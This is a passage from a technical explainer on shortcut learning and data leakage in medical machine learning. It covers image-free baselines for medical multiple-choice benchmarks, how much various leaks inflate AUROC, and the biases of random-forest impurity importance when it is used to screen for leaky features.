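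Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, applied the same idea to multiple-choice questions about medical images. They used six existing data sets, then built a set of 1,000 questions chosen or edited to contain fewer shortcuts. The table gives average accuracy.

| What the models saw | Six existing data sets | The 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% | 26.6% |
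| Question and options | 54.0% | 5.2% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 28.5% |
| Options only | 29.7% | 12.3% |

On the existing data sets, the models kept most of their accuracy without the image, so a score of 62.6% is weak evidence of how well they interpret images. Some of the remaining accuracy reflects legitimate medical reasoning, because the questions often include a patient's history that a doctor would use too. The 5.2% for the new set is far below what guessing would normally achieve, presumably because the selection removed questions that models had answered correctly without the image, including by luck. It is therefore not a fair estimate of how many shortcuts remain.

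Leading commercial models show the same weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and found that four such models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Some of that accuracy could come from guessing. With four options, a model that scores 60% with images would keep 42% of its accuracy by guessing at random without them. A stronger result came from a small text-only model that they trained on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On the test questions, it outscored the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

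Choosing questions by hand doesn't fully solve the problem. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) used 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image, but models without the image still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. Sometimes the shortcut is the most common answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model beat two models that were given the X-rays, and it answered "yes" to 92.6% of questions about whether a finding was present.

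A partial-input baseline shows that a shortcut exists in the data, but a model with the full input may not use it. Altering the suspected cue tests whether the model does, as swapping the markers did for covid-19. Wang and colleagues took 306 questions in which the correct answer was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and edited the options to remove the difference. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. The models chose the edited wrong answers more often and the unedited wrong answers less often, which suggests that they had been using length and the questions hadn't simply become harder.

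### Why feature rankings work poorly on images and text

In a table, ranking features by importance can reveal a suspicious column, such as "Egreso" in the student records. Images have no such columns. The same pixel may show a lung in one X-ray and a shoulder in the next, so its average importance means little. The information may also be in many places at once. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Scrambling any one region would barely affect such a model, so each would look unimportant even if the model relied entirely on the hospital. Text has the same problem, because a feature such as "the longest option" depends on all the options together and not on any single word.

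Researchers often use saliency maps instead, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. These maps helped DeGrave and colleagues find the markers, which are small and visible, but they are less useful for judging individual predictions. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether measuring how strongly the maps concentrated on the chest helped to identify wrong predictions. Adding this measure to the model's own confidence never raised the AUROC for detecting errors by more than 0.011. For one network, predictions whose maps concentrated more on the chest were wrong slightly more often at NIH but less often in Hanoi.

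Some cues, such as sharpness or contrast, have no location to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested for them using classifiers that each respond to only one suspected property. If such a classifier can separate covid-19 patients from others, the data contain that shortcut. The paper found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection put together by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method can only test for properties that someone already suspects. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell the emergency department's portable X-rays from inpatient X-rays every time, but nobody had noticed that the department stored them with inverted colours until Zech and colleagues looked through the images.

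### Cues that are stable where the model runs

The inverted colours would be a shortcut in a model meant for other hospitals, but using them needn't be an error in a model that runs only at Mount Sinai. Among the portable X-rays, 41.1% of those from inpatient wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department, so the department is of some use in predicting a patient's risk. Because most of the images came from the wards, however, the department alone predicts pneumonia only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.51.

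Lasko and colleagues defend the use of such information. They point out that a radiologist also wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and that nearly everything in a medical record depends on local practice. Removing all of it could ruin a model. DeGrave similarly told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that a model's shortcut of inferring covid-19 from a patient's age "is not wrong per se", but that doctors would expect the prediction to come from signs of disease in the image. A doctor who expects this can end up counting age twice. If being old doubles the odds of the disease, and both the model and the doctor allow for age, the doctor will quadruple the odds instead of doubling them.

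Not every shortcut is therefore an error, but a stable relation to the label isn't enough to make a cue useful. Chest drains indicate a treated pneumothorax in almost any hospital. A model that relies on them could still miss a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department with a collapsed lung and no drain, and that patient most needs the diagnosis. The same objection applies to using blood-pressure drugs as a feature in a model for undiagnosed hypertension.

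A cue can also become unreliable within one hospital, for example when the hospital buys a new scanner. Lasko and colleagues describe a model for eye disease that selected patients for referral to a specialist. Its error rate was 5.5% on images from the original type of scanner and 46% on images from a second type. The developers had divided the model into one part that mapped the layers of tissue in the scan and another that used the map to select patients. Retraining only the first part on images from the second type of scanner reduced the error rate for that type to 3%.

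## How much leakage raises a score

The inflation caused by a leak is the score of a pipeline with the leak minus the score of the same pipeline without it:

inflation = AUROC(with leak) − AUROC(without leak)

The scores with and without leakage must come from the same data, the same train/test split and the same type of model. AUROC varies for reasons unrelated to leakage, and an unlucky split of a few hundred patients can easily lower it by several points (a point here means 0.01). When both pipelines use the same split, luck affects both scores similarly and mostly cancels out. It doesn't cancel out this way between separate studies, such as those of the hypertension models from Maine and Australia.

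### A benchmark of 600 paired comparisons

*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) measured five kinds of split leakage in this way. The benchmark uses eight datasets (six public and two synthetic) of 150 to 6,366 cases each, three types of model and five random splits. That gives 120 pairs of scores for each kind of leakage and 600 in total. The nearest-neighbour model in the table classifies a case by the labels of the five most similar training cases.

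| What happened before or across the split | Mean inflation (points) | 95% interval | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target encoding | 2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 | 2.56 | 2.60 | 2.09 |
| Feature selection | 1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 | 2.51 | 2.53 | 0.74 |
| Test cases copied into training | 1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 | 0.65 | 1.35 | 2.55 |
| Scaling | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | – | – | – |
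| Filling in missing values | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 | – | – | – |

Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average label of the cases in it. If developers calculate the averages before splitting the data, the average that the model receives for each test case includes that case's own label, with a weight of 1/c in a category of c cases. Sharma tested this with a random category unrelated to the label, so any gain had to come from the leak.

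The leak can be strong even when the category is unrelated to the label. Suppose that half of all cases are positive and every category has five cases. The category average for a positive case is then typically 0.2 higher than for a negative case, because it includes the case's own label. Ranking cases by this average alone gives an AUROC of about 0.75, compared with 0.875 for categories of two and 0.58 for categories of 50. Sharma's measured inflation also falls as categories grow, but it is smaller because the models also had useful features. For logistic regression, inflation was 5.87 points with about two cases per category, 2.87 with five, 1.24 with ten and 0.61 with 50.

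To test feature selection, Sharma added 150 to 300 columns of noise to each dataset and kept the 25 features that best matched the labels. Selecting features before the split raised the random forest's score less than the other models' scores, plausibly because a random forest can ignore many irrelevant features.

Sharma copied a random fifth of the test cases, with their labels, into the training set. The random forest gained the most from these duplicates. A tree can keep splitting until it has isolated a single case, so it can memorise the copies. Logistic regression has only one weight per feature and can't do this. In the nearest-neighbour model, a copied test case's closest neighbour is its own copy, but that copy supplies only one of the five labels the model uses.

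Scaling and filling in missing values use no labels, and their average effect was close to zero. The larger study *Which Leakage Types Matter?* also found an effect near zero for scaling. It estimated the effect of target encoding at 2.1 points across 1,208 datasets, which is close to Sharma's estimate.

Sharma did not test leaky features. The benchmark excludes stand-ins for the label and measurements made after the outcome, and *Which Leakage Types Matter?* also excludes features that only someone who knows the subject could identify as leaks. The averages of 1.5 to 2.4 points therefore don't show how much a leaky feature adds. Two such features added about 5 points in the US heart survey, and the ventilation feature added 12 points in the covid-19 data from Mexico.

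### Leaks that change little or lower the score

An earlier paper, *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024), measured how leakage affects predictions of age, reasoning ability and attention problems from brain scans of children and young people. It reports r, the correlation between predicted and actual values, so its numbers aren't comparable with AUROC. The table shows the results for one of its four datasets, with up to 605 participants.

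| Pipeline | Age | Reasoning | Attention problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (r) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Feature selection before the split | +0.03 | +0.17 | +0.47 |
| A fifth of participants duplicated | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| Relatives in both training and test sets | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Covariates removed before the split | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

Without leakage, the scans did not predict attention problems (r = 0.01). Selecting features before splitting the data raised r to 0.48, which would look like a substantial finding. The same mistake barely changed the prediction of age, which was already good.

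Leakage between relatives made little difference, partly because 471 of the 605 participants had no family member in the dataset. In a twins-only subset of another of the four datasets, it raised r by 0.02 to 0.04.

The last row concerns covariates, variables such as sex whose influence researchers want to remove from the brain measurements. Estimating that influence from all participants together lowered the scores, probably because the adjusted measurements then have exactly zero correlation with the covariate across the whole dataset. If some correlation remains by chance in the training set, the test set has the opposite correlation, so anything the model learned from it is wrong for the test set.

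Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, showed more generally that preprocessing without labels can bias a score in either direction. A leading textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, had advised that such steps could safely come before the split. The bias Moscovich and Rosset measured differs slightly from inflation. It is the difference between a pipeline's test error and the same pipeline's error on new cases, whereas inflation compares two pipelines.

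In one of their examples, the test score is too good. Suppose the data have 100 training cases and one test case, each from one of 100 equally common towns, and the label depends only on the town. The developers merge all towns that appear only once in the data into a "rare" group and predict the overall average for it. For other towns, they predict the label they have seen there. The test case counts towards its own town's total, so its town is rare only if no training case came from there, which has a 37% probability. A new case was not counted, so its town is rare if that town appeared at most once among the 101 cases, which has a 73% probability. The expected test error is therefore half the expected error on new cases, although the merging used no labels.

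Leakage can also make a score worse than it should be. If developers keep the features with the highest variance across all cases, including test cases, they may keep a feature because a test case has an extreme value for it. Extreme values magnify any error in the model's coefficients, so the test cases are harder to predict than new ones. With few training cases, this could lead developers to reject a useful model in favour of predicting the same value for every case.

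In all their realistic examples, the bias disappears as the number of cases grows and the number of features stays the same. This fits the near-zero results for scaling in the two benchmarks, but it doesn't mean every label-free step is harmless. Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, predicted autism from brain scans taken at 17 sites, testing on one left-out site at a time. Using the left-out site's unlabeled scans to correct for differences between scanners raised the AUROC of a random forest by 3.1 points and lowered that of a neural network by 0.2. These differences are upper limits on the effect of the leak, because the clean version applied no correction to the left-out site.

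### Dividing the total among several faults

Published pipelines often have more than one fault, and it can be hard to tell how much each contributed. A case study in *bioLeak* changes one part of the evaluation at a time. The task is to predict three-year survival from the activity of 2,000 genes in 2,015 ovarian cancer samples from 14 studies.

| Evaluation | AUROC | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
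| Test on one left-out study at a time, using 100 genes chosen from the training data | 0.610 | |
| Same split, all 2,000 genes | 0.682 | +7.2 |
| Random five-fold split, all genes | 0.717 | +3.5 |
| Random split, all genes and three leaky features | 0.810 | +9.3 |

Of the 20-point rise, the first 7.2 points reflect a better model rather than inflation. They came from dropping a step that chose genes from the training data alone. That step leaked nothing, but the model did better without it because the learning algorithm does its own selection. The random split puts samples from the same study in both the training and test sets, which is leakage if the claim is that the model works in new studies. The last 9.3 points come from the leaky features, which include each patient's own outcome with random noise added.

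These contributions depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a clean pipeline scores 0.60, leak A alone raises the score to 0.75, leak B alone to 0.70, and both together to 0.80. A accounts for 15 points and B for 5 if A is added first, but each accounts for 10 if B is added first. The order matters whenever the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, for example because both leaks help with the same cases. Averaging over all possible orders would remove this dependence, but for three changes that requires scores for all eight combinations, and the case study has only four.

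Ubaida and colleagues examined a pipeline with a reported balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates) of 0.999. They first removed two questionnaire datasets in which the label follows exactly from the answers, and the score fell to 0.637. It fell to 0.557 when they stopped using the left-out site to select the model and replaced probabilities that the pipeline had generated from the labels. The next correction raised the score to 0.646 because they also switched to reporting a better system, and the last lowered it to 0.632. With the corrections made in this order, removing the questionnaires accounts for almost the entire drop. If the researchers had removed them last, correcting the other faults could have appeared to make little difference to the score.

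Correcting a fault can also raise the score. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.934 before any corrections. Patients had been followed for unequal lengths of time, and limiting follow-up to four years lowered the score to 0.833. Later corrections, including the removal of visits after the diagnosis, raised it to 0.859. The total inflation was 7.5 points, less than the 10.1 points lost in the first step. Corrections also change the data the model learns from, so the change in score at each step doesn't measure leakage alone.

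### What determines the size

Leakage can't raise AUROC by more than 1 minus the clean AUROC. In four of Sharma's datasets, the models' clean AUROC was above 0.98, and target encoding added an average of only 0.3 points. In the other four, it added an average of 4.5 points, including 9.8 on a survey about extramarital affairs with a clean AUROC of 0.703. The overall mean of 2.42 points therefore depends heavily on how many easy datasets the benchmark includes.

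Early feature selection inflated the AUROC on the Iris flower dataset by 4.9 points, even though the dataset's ordinary clean AUROC was 0.991. This increase was possible because Sharma had added noise columns, which must have lowered the clean score to about 0.95 or less.

A leak adds less to a good model even when the score is well below 1. Suppose the clean model's score and the leaky feature both follow normal distributions, with the same spread for cases and non-cases, and are independent once the label is known. Let z be the point on the standard normal curve below which a share equal to the AUROC lies (0 for an AUROC of 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9). The best combination of the two then has

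z(both) = √(z(clean)² + z(leak)²)

In the ovarian cancer data, the noisy copy of the outcome had an AUROC of 0.77 on its own. The table shows the formula's predictions for adding such a feature to models of different quality.

| Clean AUROC | AUROC with the leak | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.77 | 27 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 3 |
| 0.98 | 0.985 | 0.5 |

The formula gives about 0.825 for the ovarian case study's clean score of 0.717, close to the measured 0.810. The formula also helps explain why Rosenblatt and colleagues saw the largest effects where the scans had almost no predictive value.

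The strength of the leak matters just as much. In a separate simulation in *bioLeak*, the average clean AUROC was 0.75. Adding a future measurement of a biomarker raised it by 0.028, and adding the average outcome across the patient's records, including the current one, raised it by 0.089. Adding a nearly exact copy of the outcome raised it by 0.244, to almost the maximum of 1.

Sample size has a large effect on most split leakage. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* measured mean inflation, in points, on samples of different sizes:

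| Cases | Scaling before the split | Best of ten random seeds | Best of several models by test score | Copying rare cases before the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 11.5 | 24.7 |
| 500 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 10.9 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 3.9 | – |

A random seed is the number that determines a program's random choices. When only the best of ten seeds is reported, its advantage is mostly luck, and luck matters less in a large test set. Choosing the best model by test score still added 3.9 points with 10,000 cases, but most of this is probably not inflation, because the leaky score came from the best of several types of model and the clean score from a single type, and some types are truly better than others. A paired difference therefore needs to use the same model for both scores.

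Selecting features before the split raises scores more when there are many features per case. It added only 0.1 points on 72 ordinary datasets, but 1.8 on 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten cases. The effect of leakage in any single small study is also hard to predict. When Rosenblatt and colleagues drew samples of 100 participants and predicted reasoning ability, having relatives on both sides of the split changed r by between −0.34 and +0.25. With 400 participants, the range was −0.12 to +0.13.

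More data doesn't weaken the effect of a feature that records the outcome. In the *bioLeak* simulation, the near-copy of the outcome gave an AUROC close to 1 at every sample size from 100 to 1,000. The heart survey had hundreds of thousands of respondents, and its two leaky features still inflated the score.

### Why precision can change more than AUROC

A leak can raise one measure much more than another. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease and a model catches half of them. Without the leak, it flags 10% of healthy patients, and with the leak it flags only 2%. Among 10,000 patients, it catches 250 cases either way, but false alarms fall from 950 to 190. Precision rises from 250/1,200, or 0.21, to 250/440, or 0.57. If the model gives only a yes/no answer, its AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.74, because AUROC depends on the false-positive rate, which falls by only 8 percentage points.

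The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) behaves similarly. In the heart survey, the two leaky features raised AUROC from about 0.84 to 0.89 but AUPRC from about 0.26 to 0.42. If they had moved a random 35% of the cases to the top of the ranking, above all non-cases, AUROC would have risen by only 0.35 × 0.16, or about 0.06, because the average case already ranked above 84% of non-cases and could gain only 0.16. Precision would have been 1 for the 35% at the top and no lower than before for the rest, so AUPRC, the average of these precisions, would have been at least 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.26, or about 0.52. The actual rise to 0.42 was smaller, probably because some people with a coronary diagnosis or a chest scan had never had a heart attack.

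A leak can also raise AUROC while barely changing the precision of a warning that goes only to the 50 patients with the highest scores. This can happen when a leak that mainly identifies healthy people, such as a note about a routine discharge, moves them from the middle of the ranking to the bottom.

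## Impurity-based feature importance as a screen

Developers can measure how much a leaky feature inflates a model's measured performance only once they know which feature leaks, and a table of hospital or loan records may have hundreds of columns. A screen is a quick test that ranks or flags features for a person to examine. Training a random forest provides one with little extra computation. The algorithm already calculates how much each split improves the separation of the labels, and adding up these improvements for each feature gives its impurity-based importance, also called Gini importance or mean decrease in impurity (MDI). Zhou and Hooker (2020), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, point out that almost every tree-based model in Python reports this measure by default.

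### Gini impurity and the importance formula

Gini impurity measures how mixed the labels in a group are. For a yes/no label it is

G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of positive cases in the group. This is the probability that two random draws from the group have different labels, so it is 0 when all the labels agree and 0.5 when half of them are positive. The impurity decrease of a split is the impurity of the original group minus the average impurity of the two new groups, weighted by their sizes.

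In the example of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease, so the impurity before any split is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The table shows how each of the two possible first splits changes it.

| Split | Group | Patients | Cases | Impurity | Impurity × share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug flag | Yes | 125 | 80 | 0.4608 | 0.0576 |
| | No | 875 | 20 | 0.0447 | 0.0391 |
| Obesity flag | Yes | 310 | 40 | 0.2248 | 0.0697 |
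| | No | 690 | 60 | 0.1588 | 0.1096 |

The drug flag lowers the impurity from 0.18 to 0.0967, a decrease of 0.0833. The obesity flag lowers it only to 0.1792, a decrease of about 0.0008. The ratio is roughly 110 to 1, although the AUROCs of the two flags are 0.875 and 0.55. The gap is so wide because the decrease depends on the square of a difference. If a share a of the patients have a flag, then

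decrease = 2 × a × (1 − a) × (difference in risk)²

Patients with the drug flag have a 64% risk of the disease, compared with 2.3% for patients without it, a difference of 61.7 percentage points. For obesity, the risks are 12.9% and 8.7%, a difference of 4.2 percentage points.

A forest has many trees, and each tree may use a feature several times. The importance of feature k is

MDI(k) = (1/T) × Σ (n_t / n) × Δ_t

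where T is the number of trees and the sum runs over every split on feature k in every tree. Δ_t is the impurity decrease at that split, n_t is the number of training cases that reach it, and n is the number of training cases in the tree. A split of all 1,000 patients therefore counts in full, while a split of a group of ten counts for 1% of its decrease.

If obesity and the drug are unrelated among patients with the same label, the drug flag contributes 0.0833 when a tree splits on it first and 0.0832 when the tree splits on obesity first and then the drug. The order hardly matters, which is useful because the random choice of features at each split will often make a tree start with a feature other than the leak. Programs often rescale the importances to add up to 1. In a forest that used only these two flags, the drug would then have about 0.99 and obesity about 0.01.

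### What a strong leak looks like in the ranking

Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2025) proved in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* that dividing a feature's importance in a single tree by the impurity before the first split gives an R², the share of the variation in the training labels that the splits on that feature explain. The drug flag explains 0.0833/0.18, or 46%, and the obesity flag explains 0.4%. If a tree split first on a perfect copy of the label, that feature would explain 100%, leaving nothing for the other features to explain.

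A strong leak therefore tends to rank first. A ranking deserves a closer look if one feature has most of the importance and the next has only a small fraction of it, especially if the top feature isn't a plausible cause of the outcome. In the forest that predicted hospital deaths from billing codes, the top feature was a code for palliative care, which doesn't cause death. In the hypertension model from Maine, five of the top six features were blood-pressure drugs, which don't cause high blood pressure.

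A dominant feature can also be legitimate. The drug flag's importance, like its AUROC, is the same whether doctors prescribed the drug before or after the diagnosis, so the ranking only helps people decide which columns to investigate first.

The list is worth reading beyond the first few names, because a leak may affect only a few patients. Suppose a code, such as one for brain death in a model of hospital deaths, appears in the records of five of the 100 cases and in nobody else's. Its AUROC is only 0.525, lower than that of the obesity flag, because it does not help rank the other 95 cases. But its impurity decrease is 0.0081, about 11 times that of obesity, because everyone with the code is a case. Ranking by impurity decrease is useful for finding small groups with nearly identical labels, although this code would still rank far below the drug flag.

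Some programs report a different number as feature importance. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, mention the split count, which is the number of times the trees split on a feature and is available in XGBoost. It is a poor screen for leaks because once a tree has split on a yes/no flag, it can't usefully split on it again in either of the resulting groups. A flag that leaks the label perfectly may therefore have a count of one per tree, while age has dozens.

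### Features with many distinct values

A yes/no flag gives a tree only one way to split a group, while a blood-pressure reading may give it hundreds. With that many cut-offs, the algorithm is likely to find one that fits the labels by chance. A column of random numbers added to the table of 1,000 patients would offer 999 cut-offs. More often than not, the best of them will lower the impurity by more than the obesity flag does, even though obesity is related to the disease in this example and the random numbers are not.

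*Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) showed that random forest importances are unreliable when features differ in scale of measurement or number of categories. This applies to most tables of records, which mix dates, amounts, codes and yes/no flags.

The scikit-learn tutorial *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* demonstrates the problem with data on Titanic passengers. A model predicts who survived from features such as sex, age, fare and ticket class. The tutorial adds two columns of noise, one with a different random number for every passenger and one with three random categories. The random number ranks among the most important features by MDI. The random category ranks much lower, but its importance is also above zero. Shuffling either column in the test set barely changes the model's accuracy, so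 neither column is of real use for prediction.

Zhou and Hooker tested how strong a real signal must be to overcome this bias. They simulated 1,000 cases with one continuous feature and four categorical ones, with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories, and let only the two-category feature influence the label. That feature ranked first on average only when its correlation with the label exceeded about 0.2. In the example of 1,000 patients, the correlation with the disease is 0.68 for the drug flag and 0.065 for the obesity flag. A leak as strong as the drug flag would easily exceed such a threshold, but a weak leak in a yes/no column could rank below noise features.

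For a leak screen, the more common consequence is probably a false alarm. Zhou and Hooker also used a set of American census records often used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They added a column of random numbers, and it ranked third. Another feature in the top three was "fnlwgt", the number of people in the population whom each respondent represents. A survey weight is unlikely to help much in predicting income, and "fnlwgt" ranked last under all three corrected measures they tried. Someone screening for leaks would have seen a cryptically named feature with no plausible causal role near the top, as they would with a real leak, and could have spent a day investigating it.

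Adding random columns to the data is an easy precaution. If a suspicious feature with many distinct values ranks no higher than a random column, its rank is no reason to suspect a leak. The random column should have about as many distinct values as the feature, because a feature with many values can outrank a random yes/no flag even if it is uninformative.

Researchers disagree about why impurity-based importance favors features with many values. Strobl and colleagues attribute the bias to the choice of splits, since a feature with more cut-offs has more chances to look good. In his doctoral thesis, *Understanding Random Forests*, Louppe (2014) argues that the main cause is the small size of many groups in a tree. He grew trees that chose the feature for each split completely at random, so having more cut-offs could not make a feature more likely to be chosen, but the bias remained. In a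 sample of 120 cases with labels unrelated to any feature, the features with the most values appeared nearly three times as important as a yes/no feature.

Louppe attributes the bias to small samples, which make unrelated quantities look related. If a tree splits n_t cases into one branch for each of a useless feature's v values, the information the feature appears to have about a yes/no label is, on average, proportional to (v − 1)/n_t. A useless feature with 20 values therefore appears to have 19 times as much information as a useless yes/no feature, and both appear ten times as informative in a group of 100 as in a group of 1,000. Louppe accepts that the choice of splits makes the bias worse, so the two explanations are compatible. His explanation also leads to a simple remedy, keeping the groups large.

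### Training data, deep trees and small leaves

Useless features can accumulate importance because the algorithm calculates importance from the same cases it used to choose the splits. On those cases, the weighted average impurity after a split is never higher than the impurity before it. A split on a useless feature can therefore only increase its importance or leave it unchanged.

By default, many programs let trees grow until every final group, or leaf, contains only one label. The importances in such a tree always add up to the starting impurity, whether or not the features are predictive. Suppose the table of 1,000 patients contains only the drug flag and a random patient number. A tree splits on the drug flag first, which removes 0.0833 of the starting impurity of 0.18. To separate the remaining cases from the non-cases, it has to keep splitting on the patient number until those splits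 have removed the other 0.0967. The patient number therefore ranks as more important than the drug flag, a leak with an AUROC of 0.875.

Li and colleagues derived a limit on the size of this effect. They call a feature noisy if it is independent of the label, and they proved that the expected total importance of all the noisy features is at most

C × d × log(np) / m

where n is the number of cases, p the number of features, d the maximum depth of the trees, m the minimum number of cases in a leaf, and C a constant. The proof counts opportunities for luck. At most d cuts define any group in a tree, which allows up to about (np)^d different groups. The probability that a split on noise produces a large impurity decrease in any one group shrinks exponentially with the size of the group. Across all the groups, the largest lucky decrease is then of the order of d × log(np)/m.

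Since C is unknown, the formula doesn't predict the importance of noise in a particular forest, but it shows how the limit changes with leaf size and the number of features. Doubling the minimum leaf size halves the limit. The number of features matters much less, because only its logarithm enters the formula. With 1,000 cases, going from 50 features to 5,000 raises the limit by about 40% if the depth stays the same. Li and colleagues expect the importance of noise to be very small once the leaves contain more than about √n cases, which is 32 when n is 1,000. The proof assumes that the noisy features are independent of the useful ones, which is often untrue of medical records.

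Simulation results match the formula. Zhou and Hooker simulated data with one informative yes/no feature and nine uninformative features that had more categories. The label was positive in 55% of cases with the informative feature and 45% of those without it. In trees of depth 3, the informative feature had an average rank of 4.1 out of 10. In trees of depth 10, it ranked last in all 100 repetitions.

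Larger leaves don't necessarily make the model worse. In the Titanic example, the original forest correctly classified 100% of the training passengers and 81.4% of the test passengers. A forest with at least 20 passengers in each leaf correctly classified 81.0% of the training passengers and 83.2% of the test passengers.

Large leaves can hide a rare leak, however. If every leaf must contain at least 32 patients, no tree can split off the five patients with the telltale code, and the code's importance falls from 0.0081 to zero. It makes sense to run the screen once with large leaves, to reduce false alarms, and once with small ones, to catch codes that appear in only a few records.

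### Several copies of the same leak

Hospitals often record one event in several places, so a prescription may appear in the doctor's orders, the pharmacy's records, the nurses' chart and the bill. If the table contains five identical columns for the drug, the trees will divide their splits among them, and each column will have an importance of about 0.0833/5, or 0.017. That is still 22 times the importance of obesity, so the leak remains visible. With 50 such columns, each would have an importance of less than 0.002, and a column of random numbers could easily rank above all of them in a forest of deep trees.

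Louppe demonstrated this dilution on a digital display that forms each digit from seven light segments. He trained trees to identify the digit from which segments were lit, and the lower-left segment was the most important. When he added five or more copies of that segment to the data, it became the least important of the seven, although it was as informative as before.

The opposite can happen if the algorithm compares all the features at every split instead of a random few. It then picks the best feature every time and hardly ever uses a slightly worse one with nearly the same information, an effect known as masking. When Louppe compared all seven segments at each split instead of choosing one at random, the importance of the top segment rose from 0.66 to 0.84 and that of the weakest fell from 0.22 to 0.12. A leaky column can therefore have almost no importance because another leaky column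 gives better splits.

Deleting only the top feature may leave copies of it in the model. Developers should retrain the forest and rank the features again after each deletion, since a masked copy will then move up. Adding up the importances of related columns, such as all those derived from prescriptions, helps with dilution. Zhou and Hooker similarly turn a categorical feature into several yes/no columns and report the sum of their importances. But developers need to know which columns belong together before they can add them up.

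Correlation between features can also make MDI rank useful features below noise. Agarwal and colleagues simulated 250 cases with 100 features, 50 of which were correlated with one another. The label depended on six of those 50, plus random error. When the six explained 40% of the variation in the label, MDI ranked them slightly above the independent noise features. When they explained only 10% and the correlations were high, MDI ranked the noise features higher. The correlated features could replace one another in splits, while each noise feature had its own chance matches with the label.

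Strong leaks are less at risk. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* describes an earlier finding that random forests select uncorrelated features more often than correlated ones across all their splits, unless the effect is large, for example an odds ratio of 5. The drug flag's odds ratio is (80/20)/(45/855), or 76.

### Corrections that use left-out cases

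Several groups have tried to correct MDI by calculating it from cases that didn't influence the splits. Each tree in a random forest has such cases, called its out-of-bag cases, because its random sample leaves out about a third of the total.

Recalculating the impurity decreases on the out-of-bag cases barely helps. A split can't raise the average impurity of those cases either, so noise features still receive importance. The calculation has to account for whether the out-of-bag cases differ between the two sides of a split in the same direction as the training cases did.

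Zhou and Hooker do this by mixing the two sets of cases in the formula. They replace the impurity 1 − p² − (1 − p)² with

1 − p × p′ − (1 − p)(1 − p′)

where p is the share of positive cases among the training cases in a group and p′ is the share among the out-of-bag cases. Suppose a split on noise divides a half-positive group into two equal parts that are 60% and 40% positive. The ordinary impurity falls from 0.5 to 0.48. Among the out-of-bag cases, both parts will typically be 50% positive, so the new measure is 0.5 before the split and 0.5 after it. Zhou and Hooker proved that a feature unrelated to the label in every part of the data has an expected importance of exactly zero. In the census data, both the random numbers and the survey weight dropped to about zero or to the bottom of the ranking.

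Li and colleagues rewrote MDI as an average over cases. A split on the drug flag raises the predicted risk from 0.10 to 0.64 for a patient with the flag, a contribution of +0.54, and lowers it by 0.077 for a patient without the flag. Multiplying each patient's contribution by the label (1 or 0) and averaging over all 1,000 patients gives (80 × 0.54 − 20 × 0.077)/1,000, or 0.0417. This is half the Gini-based value of 0.0833, because Gini impurity for a yes/no label is twice the variance. Their corrected measure, MDI-oob, takes the same average over the out-of-bag cases. For a useless feature, the contributions are unrelated to the labels of those cases, so the positive and negative ones tend to cancel out.

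Neither correction lowers the importance of a leaked feature, because the out-of-bag records contain the leak too. The drug flag will still have an importance of about 0.0833. The corrections mainly remove false alarms from other features.

An older approach estimates the bias by adding artificial features that resemble the real ones but are unrelated to the label, then subtracting their importance from that of the real ones. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, developed a faster version, available in the "ranger" software. They report that it is almost as fast as ordinary MDI and is not biased by the number of categories. It also corrects a bias against genetic variants that few people have, which could matter for rare codes.

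Li and colleagues compared these measures in two tests. One used 1,000 simulated cases and 50 features with between 2 and 51 distinct values. The label depended on five features and on chance. All five had few distinct values, which is the hardest situation for MDI. The other test used real measurements from 3,912 regions of the fruit fly genome, with simulated labels. The scores in the table are AUROCs for features instead of patients, so each is the probability that a relevant feature ranks above a noisy one.

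| Measure | Simulated, leaves of 1 or more | Simulated, leaves of 100 or more | Genome, leaves of 1 or more | Genome, leaves of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
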